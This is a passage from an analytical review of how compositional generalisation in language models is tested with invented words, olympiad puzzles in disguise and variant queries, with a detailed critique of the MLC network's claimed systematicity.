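Kim and colleagues were the first to state clearly why pretrained models need such a comparison. They drew an analogy with the "wug test", a 1958 experiment in which a child hears "This is a wug. Now there are two of them" and has to supply the plural. A child who answers "wugs" must have some rule for plurals. If the creature were a slug, the child might just remember hearing "slugs". SCAN and COGS use ordinary English words, so a pretrained model could likewise rely on what it learned about those words in pretraining.

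If only the words' familiarity changed, the difference between the two scores would measure the benefit of prior knowledge. In practice, invented words also break into unusual tokens, the prompt gets longer because it has to introduce them, and the model has to learn what they mean. Roughly:

gap = benefit of prior knowledge + cost of learning the words + cost of odd tokens and longer input

A large gap could therefore come from a model that combines words perfectly well but never learned the new ones.

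### Directions in nonsense words

*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) uses spatial puzzles to make the comparison. Each puzzle is a short story about objects on a grid, followed by a question about two of them. For example, if A is directly below B, and C is one square up and to the right of A, then C is to the right of B. This puzzle has two steps because the solver has to combine two sentences. There are eight possible answers (up, down, left, right and the four diagonals), so a blind guess is right 12.5% of the time.

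In the nonsense version, eight invented words replace the directions:

| Direction | Invented words |
|---|---|
| above | eliam, picited |
| below | meanion, absol |
| left | unclust, imach |
| right | writent, voure |

Diagonals combine two words, so "eliam voure" is the upper right. The models never see this list. They get five worked examples, each told first in nonsense words and then in English, and have to work out what the words mean by matching the sentences. They then answer a question about a new story told only in nonsense words.

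| Steps | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonsense | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 37% | 99% | 51% |
| 2 | 60% | 14% | 83% | 38% |
| 5 | 29% | 14% | 65% | 34% |
| 10 | 21% | 10% | 52% | 26% |
| 20 | 15% | 15% | 36% | 20% |

McPheat and colleagues conclude that the models cannot compose the new words systematically, but the one-step scores suggest that the models mostly failed to learn the words. A one-step story is a single sentence, such as "XIC is to the eliam of XAL", and a model that knows "eliam" can answer directly from it. Some of these problems also require joining two words into a diagonal, or reversing the direction when the question names the objects in the opposite order. But both models did this almost perfectly in English, so most of the fall to 37% and 51% must come from not knowing the words.

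The longer stories add little about GPT-4o, whose invented-language score was already close to chance at two steps. The gap between its English and invented-language scores shrinks from 62 points at one step to zero at twenty only because its English score falls to the same level.

The results for o4-mini are more informative. At every story length from one to ten steps, its score on the nonsense version is between 46% and 56% of its English score. If o4-mini had special trouble combining the new words, this ratio should shrink as the stories get longer. One possible explanation for the steady ratio is that o4-mini works out the dictionary correctly in about half of the problems, translates those stories into English and then does as well as it does on stories given in English. Printing the dictionary in the prompt would test this explanation.

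The prompt also makes the words harder to learn than necessary. "Absol" and "imach" never appear on their own, so a model has to infer their meanings from diagonals. In three of the 25 paired sentences, the nonsense and English versions disagree. "Voure" means right in five sentences, but in a sixth it stands for the 6 o'clock position, which is below. One of these mistakes changes the answer: the nonsense story leads to "lower-left", while the prompt gives "left". If the test stories contain similar mistakes, even a perfect solver would lose points.

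Odd-looking words probably explain little of the fall in accuracy by themselves. Accuracy hardly changed when McPheat and colleagues gave the objects invented names. A name is only a label, so a model can use it without learning anything about it.

Another of their results shows that a drop in score can be misleading. On one-step stories in Swedish, o4-mini scored 30%, even lower than in nonsense words, although it scored 95% in Hindi and GPT-4o scored 82% in Swedish. o4-mini can presumably translate the Swedish words for left and right, so some other detail, perhaps the wording of the answers, seems a more likely cause.

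### When pretraining makes new words harder

Kim and colleagues describe the drop in T5's score as the amount by which earlier tests had overestimated the model. But pretraining can also cause a drop by making a model worse at using new words, and their own later experiments suggest this explanation.

In the harder version of their test, each invented word had its own new entry in T5's vocabulary, and T5 struggled to use these words in new grammatical positions. They ruled out the explanation that T5 couldn't produce the new entries. It had learned every training sentence that contained them, and about 97% of its answers to the test of new positions included at least one, though most of the answers were wrong.

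They then took a smaller T5 and varied the amount of text it had processed before training on COGS:

| Pretraining text | New words in a familiar position | New words in a new position |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 87% |
| 1 million tokens | 83% | 79% |
| 50 million | 69% | 60% |
| 100 million | 94% | 92% |
| 1 billion | 88% | 84% |
| 1 trillion | 80% | 33% |

The network without pretraining did almost as well in new positions as in familiar ones, while the fully pretrained one fell from 80% to 33%. This may be because every word in an untrained network starts out as random numbers, so the invented words are no different from the rest, whereas in a pretrained network they are the only words that have had no earlier training.

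Kim and colleagues present this as a case where more training data makes performance worse, but the trend is uneven. The best network was pretrained on 100 million tokens, and performance collapses only in the last row, where the pretraining text also changed from Wikipedia to a general web collection. The experiment shows that the fully pretrained network was bad at using new vocabulary entries, but not that the amount of text was the cause.

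Pretraining also appears to help in ways unrelated to the test words. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that models pretrained only on non-English text, or only on programming code, did better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch, although both benchmarks are in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the scores worse. So some of what a model gains from pretraining should remain when the vocabulary changes, and comparing familiar with invented words won't detect it.

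New vocabulary entries are an extreme case. When "dax" appears in a prompt, a chatbot processes it as a string of tokens already in its vocabulary. T5 did the same in the milder version of the test, and its scores fell much less. Kim and colleagues consider that version closer to how a model or a person encounters an unknown word.

### Olympiad puzzles in disguise

Comparing two versions of a problem controls for the difficulty of learning words if both versions require the same learning. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) met this condition using 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives words or phrases from a real language with their translations. The solver must work out how the language works and then translate new phrases.

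The researchers disguised each language by consistently swapping its letters. Both versions contain the same patterns to discover, but knowing the language helps only with the original.

The swaps had to preserve the logic of the puzzle. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" has four forms, and the word's last vowel determines which one to use. Each form goes with two of the eight vowels. The suffix is "-siz" when the last vowel is e or i, and "-suz" when it is o or u.

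The vowels in each pair are pronounced with the lips and tongue in similar positions. Swapping letters at random would split the pairs and could make the puzzle unsolvable, so experts wrote separate swapping rules for each puzzle. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and found that the disguised puzzles could still be solved by the same reasoning. The benchmark has up to six disguises per puzzle and 6,995 items in total, scored by exact match.

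The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles. GPT-5 did best on the disguised ones, scoring 48% overall, with 81% at the easiest level and 31% at the hardest. The newest models in the paper date from 2025, so current models may score much higher.

Several checks suggest that knowledge of the languages explains much of the gap. In one, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original items right, such as translating "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any examples, but only 2% of the disguised ones.

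The drop in scores also varied by language. Disguising the language lowered scores by 59 points on both a Japanese and a Finnish puzzle, and by 57 points on an Italian one. At the two hardest levels, the drop tended to be larger for languages with more speakers, which are likely to be better represented in training data. If strange spelling alone caused the drop, it should be just as large for languages with few speakers.

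Memorised answers are unlikely to be the main cause, because a similar drop appeared on five puzzles that the olympiad had not yet published online.

Strange spelling does have some effect, however. The researchers gave 172 people either the original or the disguised version of one of six easy puzzles. People given the disguised version scored 5.7 percentage points lower, presumably because the text looked less like a natural language. On the same six puzzles, the models' scores fell by 8.6 points on average, and the reasoning models' scores fell by only 5.8. Whatever lowered people's scores may therefore be enough to explain the reasoning models' drop on easy puzzles. The researchers don't report a human trial on harder puzzles, where the models had more to gain from knowing the language.

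Khouja and colleagues also tested whether awkward tokens were the cause by making the model Aya-23-35B read the words letter by letter. Its score on disguised puzzles didn't improve, but it had solved only 5% of them to begin with, so this is a weak test.

GPT-5's score also drops from 48% to 29% when each puzzle is scored by the model's worst result across its versions. The researchers take this as a sign of brittle reasoning, but some of the drop is automatic, because the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average.

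### Problems where the words need no meaning

A logic problem can be solved even when its nouns are invented words with no meaning. If all wugs are blumps and no blumps are daxes, then no wugs are daxes, whatever these things may be. The inference depends on "all" and "no", which keep their English meanings, so a model has no new vocabulary to learn. With real words, a model could answer from prior knowledge instead of logic. For example, it could judge that no cats are tulips without using the premises.

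In *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025), Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues trained three Qwen models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on problems of this kind. The model receives a list of statements and a conclusion, and must pick the smallest set of statements that proves the conclusion. The training follows the pattern of MLC. Each episode contains three solved examples that use the same type of inference as the query.

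The researchers wrote out each list of statements ten times, with different pseudowords each time. A model that associates a conclusion with particular words would fail when the words change, so this training favors learning the form of the argument. After training, the small models outperformed GPT-4o and o3-mini. Those two had no special training and received at most three examples, so the result supports the training method more than it counts against the larger models.

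Researchers can also design tests in which familiar patterns mislead a model. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, gave models written descriptions of fictional languages and asked them to produce text that follows the rules. They designed the rules so that correct output would be unlikely in ordinary text. The title refers to the claim that language models only recombine superficial patterns from their training data.

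Five systems each produced 50 outputs per rule: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, Qwen with written reasoning and Qwen without it. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one system, and most systems followed most of the rules. In a translation task, some outputs matched the answer key exactly.

Familiarity does not explain these successes well, because it would have favoured a different output. But the prompts stated the rules and gave no examples, so the models only had to apply the rules, while a learner in the colour task must also discover them. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some abstraction of this kind exists in language models.

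### Are invented words really empty?

People find hints of meaning in pseudowords, although every test that uses them assumes they have no prior meaning. English words that begin with "gl", such as "glitter" and "glow", often have to do with light, so a new word like "glim" might suggest brightness. Sound can also suggest meaning. In a well-known experiment, most people match "kiki" to a spiky shape and "bouba" to a rounded one.

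Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, compared the intuitions of 120 Italian speakers with results from five language models. Half of the speakers saw a real word and two pseudowords, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism) with "enfi" and "mavinchi", and chose the pseudoword that seemed closer in meaning. The other half saw one pseudoword and chose between two real words.

People often disagreed, on average about as much as in a 71 to 29 split, but their preferences were far from random. When Chen and colleagues randomly divided the participants into halves, the two halves' preferences correlated at about 0.85 in the first experiment and 0.90 in the second.

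The hints come at least partly from spelling. A simple program called fastText estimates a word's meaning from its overlapping letter sequences, and its predictions matched people's individual choices 66% of the time in the first experiment and 58% in the second (chance is 50%). However, the experimenters had used fastText to select items so that one option would be closer in meaning, so pseudowords chosen without regard to meaning would probably carry weaker hints.

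The language models' choices mostly did not match these intuitions. When both options were pseudowords, the models matched people's choices 49% to 59% of the time, and only Minerva, a model trained largely on Italian, was reliably above chance. When the options were real words, the other four models were above chance with at least one of the two prompts, but none matched people's choices more than 60% of the time.

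Low agreement with people doesn't prove that a model finds no meaning in the words, since it may pick up different hints. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times on every item. Random guessing between two options would give the same answer all three times on a quarter of items. o4-mini did so on only 16% to 32%, so it may well have been guessing. GPT-4o, when told to answer as a native Italian speaker, gave the same answer all three times on 60% of the items in the first experiment but agreed with people only 54% of the time. It seems to have had stable preferences that people didn't share, although a habit of picking the option on one side would produce the same results.

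Tokenisation is a likely source of such differences. GPT-4o receives "mesetta" as "mes" and "etta", and "-etta" is a real Italian suffix meaning "small". But it receives "silargloipe" as "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", which offer no obvious clue to the meaning. The splits can also create false clues. "Glisten" becomes "g" and "listen", whereas "glitter" becomes "gl" and "itter", which preserves the "gl" that hints at light.

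The invented vocabularies described so far also contain possible hints. "Lug" in the gold grammar is an English verb meaning to drag something heavy. In DecompSR, "writent" means "right" and begins with "write", which sounds the same. Nobody has shown that these resemblances affect the scores, but they would be easy to avoid.

The original colour experiment randomly reassigned the words for each participant, so no hint in the words could consistently favour the correct answers. The eight direction words in DecompSR keep the same meanings throughout the examples, so any hint they carry could affect every problem. The MLC network receives each word as a single symbol, without its spelling, but its accuracy still depends on which words are paired with which colours.

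### Reading the gap

A lower score in invented words shows that something about the familiar version helped. It is evidence of weak composition only if the model can also use the new words correctly in simple problems. T5 with new vocabulary entries comes closest to meeting this condition, because it did much better with those entries in familiar positions than in new ones. The two models in DecompSR do not meet it, because they failed many problems that required little more than knowing a single word.

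Equal scores are easy to misread too. GPT-4o scored 15% on twenty-step stories in both English and nonsense, but only because it was close to guessing in both. Equal scores can also hide two differences that cancel out. In DecompSR's examples, the nonsense sentences follow a couple of fixed patterns, while the English ones use varied descriptions, such as clock positions and compass directions. The plainer wording may have offset some of the difficulty of the new words.

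If the model scores equally high with familiar and invented words, its success doesn't depend on knowing the familiar ones. It may still depend on having seen the same rules before, because changing the words doesn't change the rules. This could happen with the published colour task.

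## Changing the words, the query or the number of repetitions

Invented words prevent a language model from relying on prior knowledge of vocabulary. The MLC network has no such knowledge, because it met its eight pseudowords only in training episodes where their meanings kept changing. Replacing one pseudoword with another should therefore not affect its accuracy. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this, along with new queries in the same language and versions of "fep" that repeat a colour more or fewer than three times.

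Goodale and Mascarenhas used the best run of the algebraic-only variant that Lake and Baroni had released, and wrote that it was reported as "perfectly systematic". In the 2023 paper, Lake and Baroni use that phrase for the best run of their main variant, meaning that it got all ten published queries right. The difference matters little here, because Goodale and Mascarenhas found the same problems in the other variants, and Willkomm and colleagues found similar limits in all three networks they took from the release.

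### New queries in the same language

Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the fourteen study examples of the gold grammar and replaced the query with 100 random phrases from the same language. They tried each phrase with many different pairings of words and colours. The network answered 51 phrases correctly under every pairing, 24 under some pairings and 25 under none.

Its average accuracy on these phrases must therefore lie between 51% and 75%, although algebraic-only networks averaged about 95% on the 200 other new grammars. The random phrases were probably harder, since most queries from those grammars use at most one function word. When Willkomm and colleagues varied query length in their rebuilt network, accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word queries to 64.5% on eight-word queries, all within the range covered in training. They also tested a rule that swaps the order of two phrases, as "kiki"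 does. On seven-word queries, the network was right 74% to 78% of the time if one phrase was a single word, but only 36% to 51% if both were longer.

The network correctly answers "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", one of the original ten published queries. When Goodale and Mascarenhas changed only the first word, to get "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", the network was wrong under more than half of the pairings. They compare this to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but is stumped by "Dan introduced Claire to Anne".

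### The query with six identical circles

The published query is easier than its variant for a reason unrelated to the network. Its only colour word is "zup", so every circle in the answer is YELLOW, and exact match can check only the number of circles. Several readings of the phrase happen to give the same number.

In the gold grammar, "kiki" applies last and swaps its two sides:

⟦zup blicket zup kiki zup fep⟧ → ⟦zup fep⟧ ⟦zup blicket zup⟧

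Each bracket gives three YELLOWs, so the total is six whether or not the learner reverses them.

A learner could also group the words differently, with "blicket" applying last and surrounding everything to its right:

⟦zup blicket zup kiki zup fep⟧ → ⟦zup⟧ ⟦zup kiki zup fep⟧ ⟦zup⟧

The middle bracket gives four YELLOWs, three from "zup fep" and one from the other "zup". With one more on each side, the total is again six. Even a learner who knew none of the function words and wrote one YELLOW for each of the six words would get the answer right. The query does rule out some mistakes, such as applying "fep" last and repeating everything before it, which would give twelve circles.

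With "dax" in first place, the readings come apart:

| How the learner reads the phrase | zup blicket zup kiki zup fep | dax blicket zup kiki zup fep |
|---|---|---|
| "kiki" applies last and swaps its sides (gold grammar) | six YELLOWs | YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED |
| "kiki" applies last and keeps its sides in order | six YELLOWs | RED YELLOW RED YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW |
| "blicket" applies last | six YELLOWs | RED YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED |

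The network's success on the published query is therefore weak evidence that it had the right rules, and its failure on the variant is less surprising than it seems given that only one word changed. The other published six-word query, "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep", is a better test because each of the three readings gives a different answer. A network that gets all ten queries right has handled "kiki" correctly in this query, which has three different colour words.

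The ambiguity seems to have made little difference to people. According to the published counts, 15 of 20 people answered the six-YELLOW query correctly, one more than for the other six-word query.

Goodale and Mascarenhas chose their variant after finding that the network often failed on it, so the network's score there is not typical of the language as a whole. Its score on the 100 random phrases is a better guide to its overall performance. The variant is useful for showing what the network's errors look like.

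### The same query in other words and colours

The network's answers to "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" depended on which words and colours filled the roles. The table gives the answers in the standard words, but Goodale and Mascarenhas ran the query with 4,320 pairings. They first presented the study examples in one fixed order. Lake then suggested that they shuffle the examples, in case the network had trouble only with that order.

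| Answer | Pairings, fixed order | Pairings, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED (correct) | 1,993 (46%) | 2,785 (64%) |
| YELLOWs with a RED at each end | 1,045 (24%) | 934 (22%) |
| all the YELLOWs, then both REDs | 1,282 (30%) | 598 (14%) |
| another answer | 0 | 3 |

Goodale and Mascarenhas attribute the answers with a RED at each end to the reading in which "blicket" applies last. Counting these answers as correct would raise accuracy to about 70% with the fixed order and 86% with shuffling, but it would be too generous, because the study example "wif blicket dax kiki lug" rules out that reading. No reading of the phrase puts both REDs at the end.

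Lake's suggestion was reasonable, since the network had trained on shuffled examples and any single order might be unlucky. Shuffling helped mainly by halving the answers that fit no reading. The share of answers with a RED at each end hardly changed, and the network still failed on more than a third of the pairings. The improvement is also a sign of fragility, because reordering the examples adds no information.

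The choice of held-out colour, the one that "zup" stands for, made an even larger difference:

| Held-out colour | Correct, fixed order | Correct, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| green | 62% | 73% |
| blue | 56% | 60% |
| red | 54% | 76% |
| purple | 50% | 69% |
| pink | 38% | 67% |
| yellow | 16% | 41% |

Each percentage is based on 720 pairings, so the gap between yellow and the other colours is too large to be due to chance. The standard assignment used here, in which "zup" means YELLOW, is in the worst group.

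A learner that treats its symbols as arbitrary should show no such differences. Suppose we exchange YELLOW and BLUE throughout a problem, in both the study examples and the correct answer. The pattern is unchanged, so a learner who relies on it should give the same answer with the two colours exchanged. All 4,320 pairings are the same problem under different names, so the learner should get either all of them right or all of them wrong. A written grammar has this property automatically. Its rule for "fep" copies the output of the preceding word, regardless of colour.

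The design of the MLC network doesn't guarantee the same. The network stores a separate list of numbers for each symbol, and these lists start out random. Each training episode assigns words and colours at random, so every symbol gets similar practice, but this doesn't force the network to treat the symbols identically. The network's poor results on yellow are probably an accident of this one training run, and another run might well produce poor results on a different colour.

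Of the 100 random phrases, only the 24 with mixed results depended on the pairing. Lake and Baroni's best run scored perfectly across 100 random assignments, so the published queries showed no effect of the names. The effect seems to appear on phrases that the network can only just handle, where a small difference between two symbols may be enough to change the answer.

### Repeating once, four times or nine times

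Goodale and Mascarenhas next changed the language by making "fep" repeat a colour *n* times instead of three. They kept the rest of the gold grammar and adjusted the study examples to match. With *n* = 5, "dax fep" means five REDs. A person who has understood "repeat three times" would presumably have no trouble with five or nine.

The network could learn the rule for *n* from 2 to 8 but not for *n* = 1 or *n* = 9. These limits match its training exactly, because every function word in the training grammars strings together two to eight outputs. Outside this range, the network failed even to copy the answers given in the study examples.

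The failure at nine is weak evidence about whether the network had inferred the rule. Willkomm and colleagues gave their networks the correct first eight colours of a longer answer and found that the networks then stopped with a probability of at least 98%. A network that stops after eight colours would fail on nine repetitions even if it had inferred the rule, and would also fail to copy a nine-colour answer.

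The failure at *n* = 1 is more revealing. Here "fep" changes nothing, so "dax fep" is RED and "zup fep" is YELLOW. The network can write a one-colour answer, because it does so whenever the query is a single colour word. But it can't give one colour as the result of a function word, a case that never appeared in training. Willkomm and colleagues independently found that their transformer scored 0% on rules of this kind.

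Accuracy fell gradually as *n* increased from 2 to 8. Goodale and Mascarenhas link this to the rarity of longer rules in training, but the length of the whole answer may matter more. The answer to "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep" has *n* + 3 circles, so when *n* is 6 or more, it is longer than the eight circles the network was trained to produce. Willkomm and colleagues avoided this problem by testing one function word at a time on single colour words. Their networks scored above 93% for every rule length from two to eight, so rare rules don't seem to be hard in themselves.

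The limits at 1 and 9 might still only mean that the network cannot go beyond its training range. At a reviewer's suggestion, Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the middle of the range by training new networks on different mixtures of rules, including one without any rule of length four. The network trained on that mixture could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although its training included both shorter and longer lengths.

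This result is consistent with the near-perfect scores that Lake and Baroni report in *Supplementary Information* on 26 rules absent from training. All 26 had eight outputs, and the network had trained on many other rules of that length, so it only needed to produce new arrangements of colours at a familiar length. Goodale and Mascarenhas removed all rules of one length from training, and the network could not handle them.

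Lake and Baroni also trained a network on all lengths from two to eight equally often, and it had trouble generalising at all. This result is harder to interpret because, as they note, not every training run succeeds, so some of the trouble may have come from an unsuccessful run rather than from the mixture of rules.

### How much the original claim allows for

Lake and Baroni had already stated that MLC should succeed only on episodes like those in training. A language in which "fep" repeats a colour nine times is unlike those episodes, and so is one with four repetitions if the network never saw a rule of that length. The failures on these languages confirm the stated limit. Willkomm and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of MLC, agree that this limit predicts the collapse beyond eight symbols.

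The condition does not cover the other failures. "Dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" has six words and six circles, and it uses the published rules and study examples. Changing which colour is held out does not make an episode any less like the training episodes. The condition can fairly be read as describing only where MLC can succeed, without guaranteeing a perfect score on every query. But on that reading, MLC can have a high average on familiar episodes and still have exactly the gaps that a systematic learner should not have.

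Nye and colleagues found that the accuracy of their solver, which writes out its grammar, did not fall as answers got longer, whereas a network that answered directly got worse. However, the two approaches were also trained differently. Some of the solver's training grammars contained a function word that leaves a colour unchanged, so its training would already have covered a repetition count of one.

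### People have not taken these tests

Lake and Baroni claimed that their network is about as systematic as people, so the network's errors alone can't refute them. The volunteers answered only the ten published queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that people might make the same mistakes on the new queries, though they strongly suspect otherwise. They argue that it is up to those who claim the challenge is resolved to find out.

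On the variant query, the existing data do not clearly favour people. The network was right in 64% of pairings with shuffled examples, while 70% of people were right on "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep", which has the same pattern. The effect of colour might distinguish people from the network better. It would be very surprising if people's accuracy fell from 62% to 16% because "zup" was yellow instead of green. The original experiment could not have shown such an effect, since Lake and colleagues gave each person only one random assignment and counted only 20 to 25 people per query.

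The repetition tests would be easy to run with volunteers. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people who had learned words for other numbers of repetitions would have no difficulty with a word for four, and they are probably right. The result for a word meaning "once" is less certain, because such a word adds nothing and people expect each word to contribute a circle of its own. Some volunteers might look for a hidden meaning in "fep", but they would almost certainly still be able to copy "dax fep" from the screen.

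### The argument that behaviour is not enough

Goodale and Mascarenhas would say that the 1988 challenge would remain unmet even if the network had passed every test, because correct answers alone don't explain systematicity. Their experiments are evidence against calling the network systematic, but not evidence for this philosophical claim.

The failures also do not show that neural networks cannot be systematic, a claim Fodor and Pylyshyn never made. They suggested that networks might describe how a brain implements a symbolic system, which would require the networks to be capable of systematic behaviour. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* concludes that a single network with compositional abilities would not contradict them, but that a training method which reliably produced such networks would contradict their main criticism. On this view, behaviour matters to the philosophical dispute, provided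 that the evidence covers many trained networks and not only the best one. Goodale and Mascarenhas also ask for an explanation of why gaps could not arise.

Symbolic systems don't meet that demand automatically either. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede in a footnote that someone could write a grammar in which only Ann can introduce people and Bill and Claire can only be introduced. Such a grammar would understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". They argue that it needs an extra restriction, whereas the simplest symbolic grammar understands both sentences. There is no comparable reason to expect an ordinary network to understand both.

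Paul Smolensky, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main opponents in the 1980s, accepted this contrast and tried to address it through the design of the network. He proposed networks that represent each part of a sentence by combining one set of numbers for the word with another for its role, such as the person who introduces or the person introduced. The same operation can then put any word in any role. MLC relies on training instead of changing the network's design, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether a particular network has learned to treat words and roles separately.

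Willkomm and colleagues argue that errors on behavioural tests can show that a network does not apply its rules systematically, but that correct answers cannot show that it does. To show that, researchers would have to recover an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations and demonstrate that it accounts for the network's answers, including the wrong ones.

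## Changing the structure of the rules

A test language can have new words and colours but use rules that appeared in training. Lake and Baroni tested MLC on 200 languages besides the gold grammar, and 178 of them combine three function-word rules that had already occurred together in training. That count comes from Willkomm and colleagues and refines the count of 179 in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, a paper by several of the same researchers. The newer analysis also considers the order of the rules, which determines how some phrases break into parts. Even with the order included, 147 of the 200 languages match a training language.

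A network could therefore do well on most of the 200 languages by recognising a familiar set of rules and working out what each word stands for. The counts don't prove that MLC works this way, since a network that inferred the rules would get the same scores. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at MLC's mistakes or change the rules.

### Confusing "twice" with "thrice"

The network makes its worst mistakes in language 133 of the 200, where it often reads "fep" (twice) as "gazzer" (thrice) and gets only 41% of its answers right.

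That score comes from sampling ten answers for each query. Sampling lowers the network's score in every language, but its average over all 200 languages is 83.8%, about twice its score here. Willkomm and colleagues found the same weakness in five networks, which scored between 37% and 42%. One of the five is a recurrent network, and another was trained only on correct answers. The difficulty therefore seems to come from the language and not from one unlucky training run.

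This is the worst case out of 200, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, but the kind of mistake is more interesting. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* distinguishes between a learner who applies a wrong rule consistently and one whose answers fit no single set of rules. Here, only one study example contains "fep". It has the form "dax gazzer fep", and its answer is six circles, whereas someone who believed that "fep" triples would expect nine. Willkomm and colleagues' rebuilt transformer copied every study example correctly in all 200 languages, so it gave six circles for this phrase, but it still tended to triple in new queries with "fep".

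### Three levels of evidence

Willkomm and colleagues rank the evidence for compositional skill in three levels. The weakest is accuracy on a benchmark whose test problems come from the same random procedure as the training problems. The second is behaviour under controlled changes, where researchers alter one feature, such as the length of a query or the position of a function word, and check whether the network still applies the rules shown in its study examples. The strongest is an explicit grammar recovered from inside the network, which Willkomm and colleagues require as proof of systematicity. Their own experiments cover the first two levels.

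The third level is very demanding. Nobody has recovered a grammar from a person's brain, and Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred from what people can understand that human thought is systematic. The second level allows a fairer comparison between networks and people, because volunteers could take the same tests.

### What the 95% consists of

The rebuilt transformer's benchmark score of 95.2% is an average over easy and hard queries. The transformer was right more than 99% of the time if the query had no function word, or if the last function word to apply acted on a single colour word before it, as "fep" does in the gold grammar. If the last function word to apply could take a phrase on either side, as "kiki" can, accuracy was 74.0%. Easy queries dominate the average, since about three quarters of the queries belong to the four types on which both the transformer and the recurrent network scored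 above 90%.

A few of the errors may be unavoidable because the study examples don't always show every function word. In a separate sample of about 4,000 queries with one function word each, accuracy was 29% if no study example used that word, 77% if one did and 89% if at least two did. But only 59 of the queries had no study example with the word, so missing examples explain little of the overall error.

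Query length matters much more. As noted earlier, accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word queries to 64.5% on eight-word queries. This could be because longer queries come from harder languages, so Willkomm and colleagues also compared lengths within the same 293 languages, keeping the study examples fixed. On queries with at least one function word, accuracy still fell from 92.7% at three words to 67.1% at eight.

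Part of this decline is unrelated to function words. To answer "dax lug wif zup dax lug wif lug", a learner only has to translate each word in turn. The transformer got 64.0% of such eight-word lists right, compared with 98.8% of queries that repeat one colour word eight times. It apparently loses track of its position in long, varied lists, so a low score on long queries does not by itself show that a network has the wrong rules.

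The number of study examples also matters. With 40 examples instead of the usual 14, the transformer had far more evidence about the rules, but its accuracy on new queries dropped to 2%, and it could copy only 4% of the study examples. The input was also much longer than any in training.

### New arrangements and new kinds of rule

Length varied during training, but the meta-grammar always placed the same restrictions on where function words appear and how they use their arguments. Willkomm and colleagues changed these restrictions one at a time. Every changed rule acts on single colour words, so one study example is enough to show what it does.

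As a control, the researchers also needed new rules that keep every fixed property, and they found them among rules that string together seven outputs. Two arguments can fill seven places in 126 ways if each occurs at least once. In the training languages, 19 of these arrangements occurred only with function words that accept whole phrases on at least one side. To make the control rules, the researchers paired these 19 arrangements with single-word arguments.

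The table shows the rebuilt transformer's results. The sample phrases use the standard colours, with "fep" in the role of the changed function word.

| Rule | Sample phrase and answer | Study examples copied correctly | New queries correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| seven outputs, familiar pairing | – | 100% | 96% |
| seven outputs, new pairing | – | 100% | 95% |
| function word before one argument | fep dax → RED RED | 91% | 45% |
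| function word before two arguments | fep dax wif → GREEN RED | 69% | 13% |
| function word after two arguments | dax wif fep → GREEN RED | 68% | 15% |
| three arguments | dax fep wif lug → BLUE RED GREEN | 100% | 34% |
| second argument ignored | dax fep wif → RED RED | 100% | 31% |
| first argument ignored | dax fep wif → GREEN GREEN | 99% | 40% |

The network handled the new pairings as well as the familiar ones, but after a change to one fixed property it got only 13% to 45% of new queries right. The changed rules appeared just as often in the study examples. Two of the low scores are hard to interpret because the network could not reliably copy the examples when a function word stood before or after two arguments. It copied the examples of the last three rules almost perfectly but could not apply those rules to other words.

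When a function word came first, the network's usual mistake was to give it a colour and then list the colours of the other words in order. People make similar one-to-one errors, and MLC's main variant was deliberately trained on such errors, but the variant trained only on correct answers made this mistake just as often. A likely reason is that every phrase in the training languages begins with a colour word, so a network can learn to treat any first word as one.

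The transformer failed even more clearly on words that stand for more than one colour. In training, a colour word never stood for more than one circle. Suppose "dax" means BLUE YELLOW, but the study examples show it only inside longer phrases. Given "dax" alone, the transformer produced a single colour in all 1,000 episodes of this kind, including 328 in which it had copied every study example correctly. When the word not shown alone stood for only one colour, the transformer was right every time.

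The control is also a weak test of new rules, because an answer can have at most eight colours, which leaves a rule with seven outputs almost no room for longer phrases as arguments. Its examples therefore look the same whether the hidden grammar allows whole phrases or only single words. Although the 19 pairings were new in the grammar, the network had almost certainly seen examples just like them.

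This changes how to interpret the near-perfect scores that Lake and Baroni report on 26 rules absent from training. Those rules take only single words as arguments, so some of them may have been new only in the same limited sense. All 26 also kept every fixed property in the table, so they did not involve the kind of change that makes the network fail.

### A chain that fails although its parts succeed

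Failures on new kinds of rule are what Lake and Baroni's own condition predicts, because the network had no practice with them. Willkomm and colleagues therefore ran another test with only familiar ingredients. It uses two rules of types that occur in training, one that reverses its two sides and one that joins them in the original order. They call the rules f and g. In this example, "kiki" is f and "tufa" is g:

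⟦*x*₁ kiki *x*₂⟧ → ⟦*x*₂⟧ ⟦*x*₁⟧

⟦*x*₁ tufa *x*₂⟧ → ⟦*x*₁⟧ ⟦*x*₂⟧

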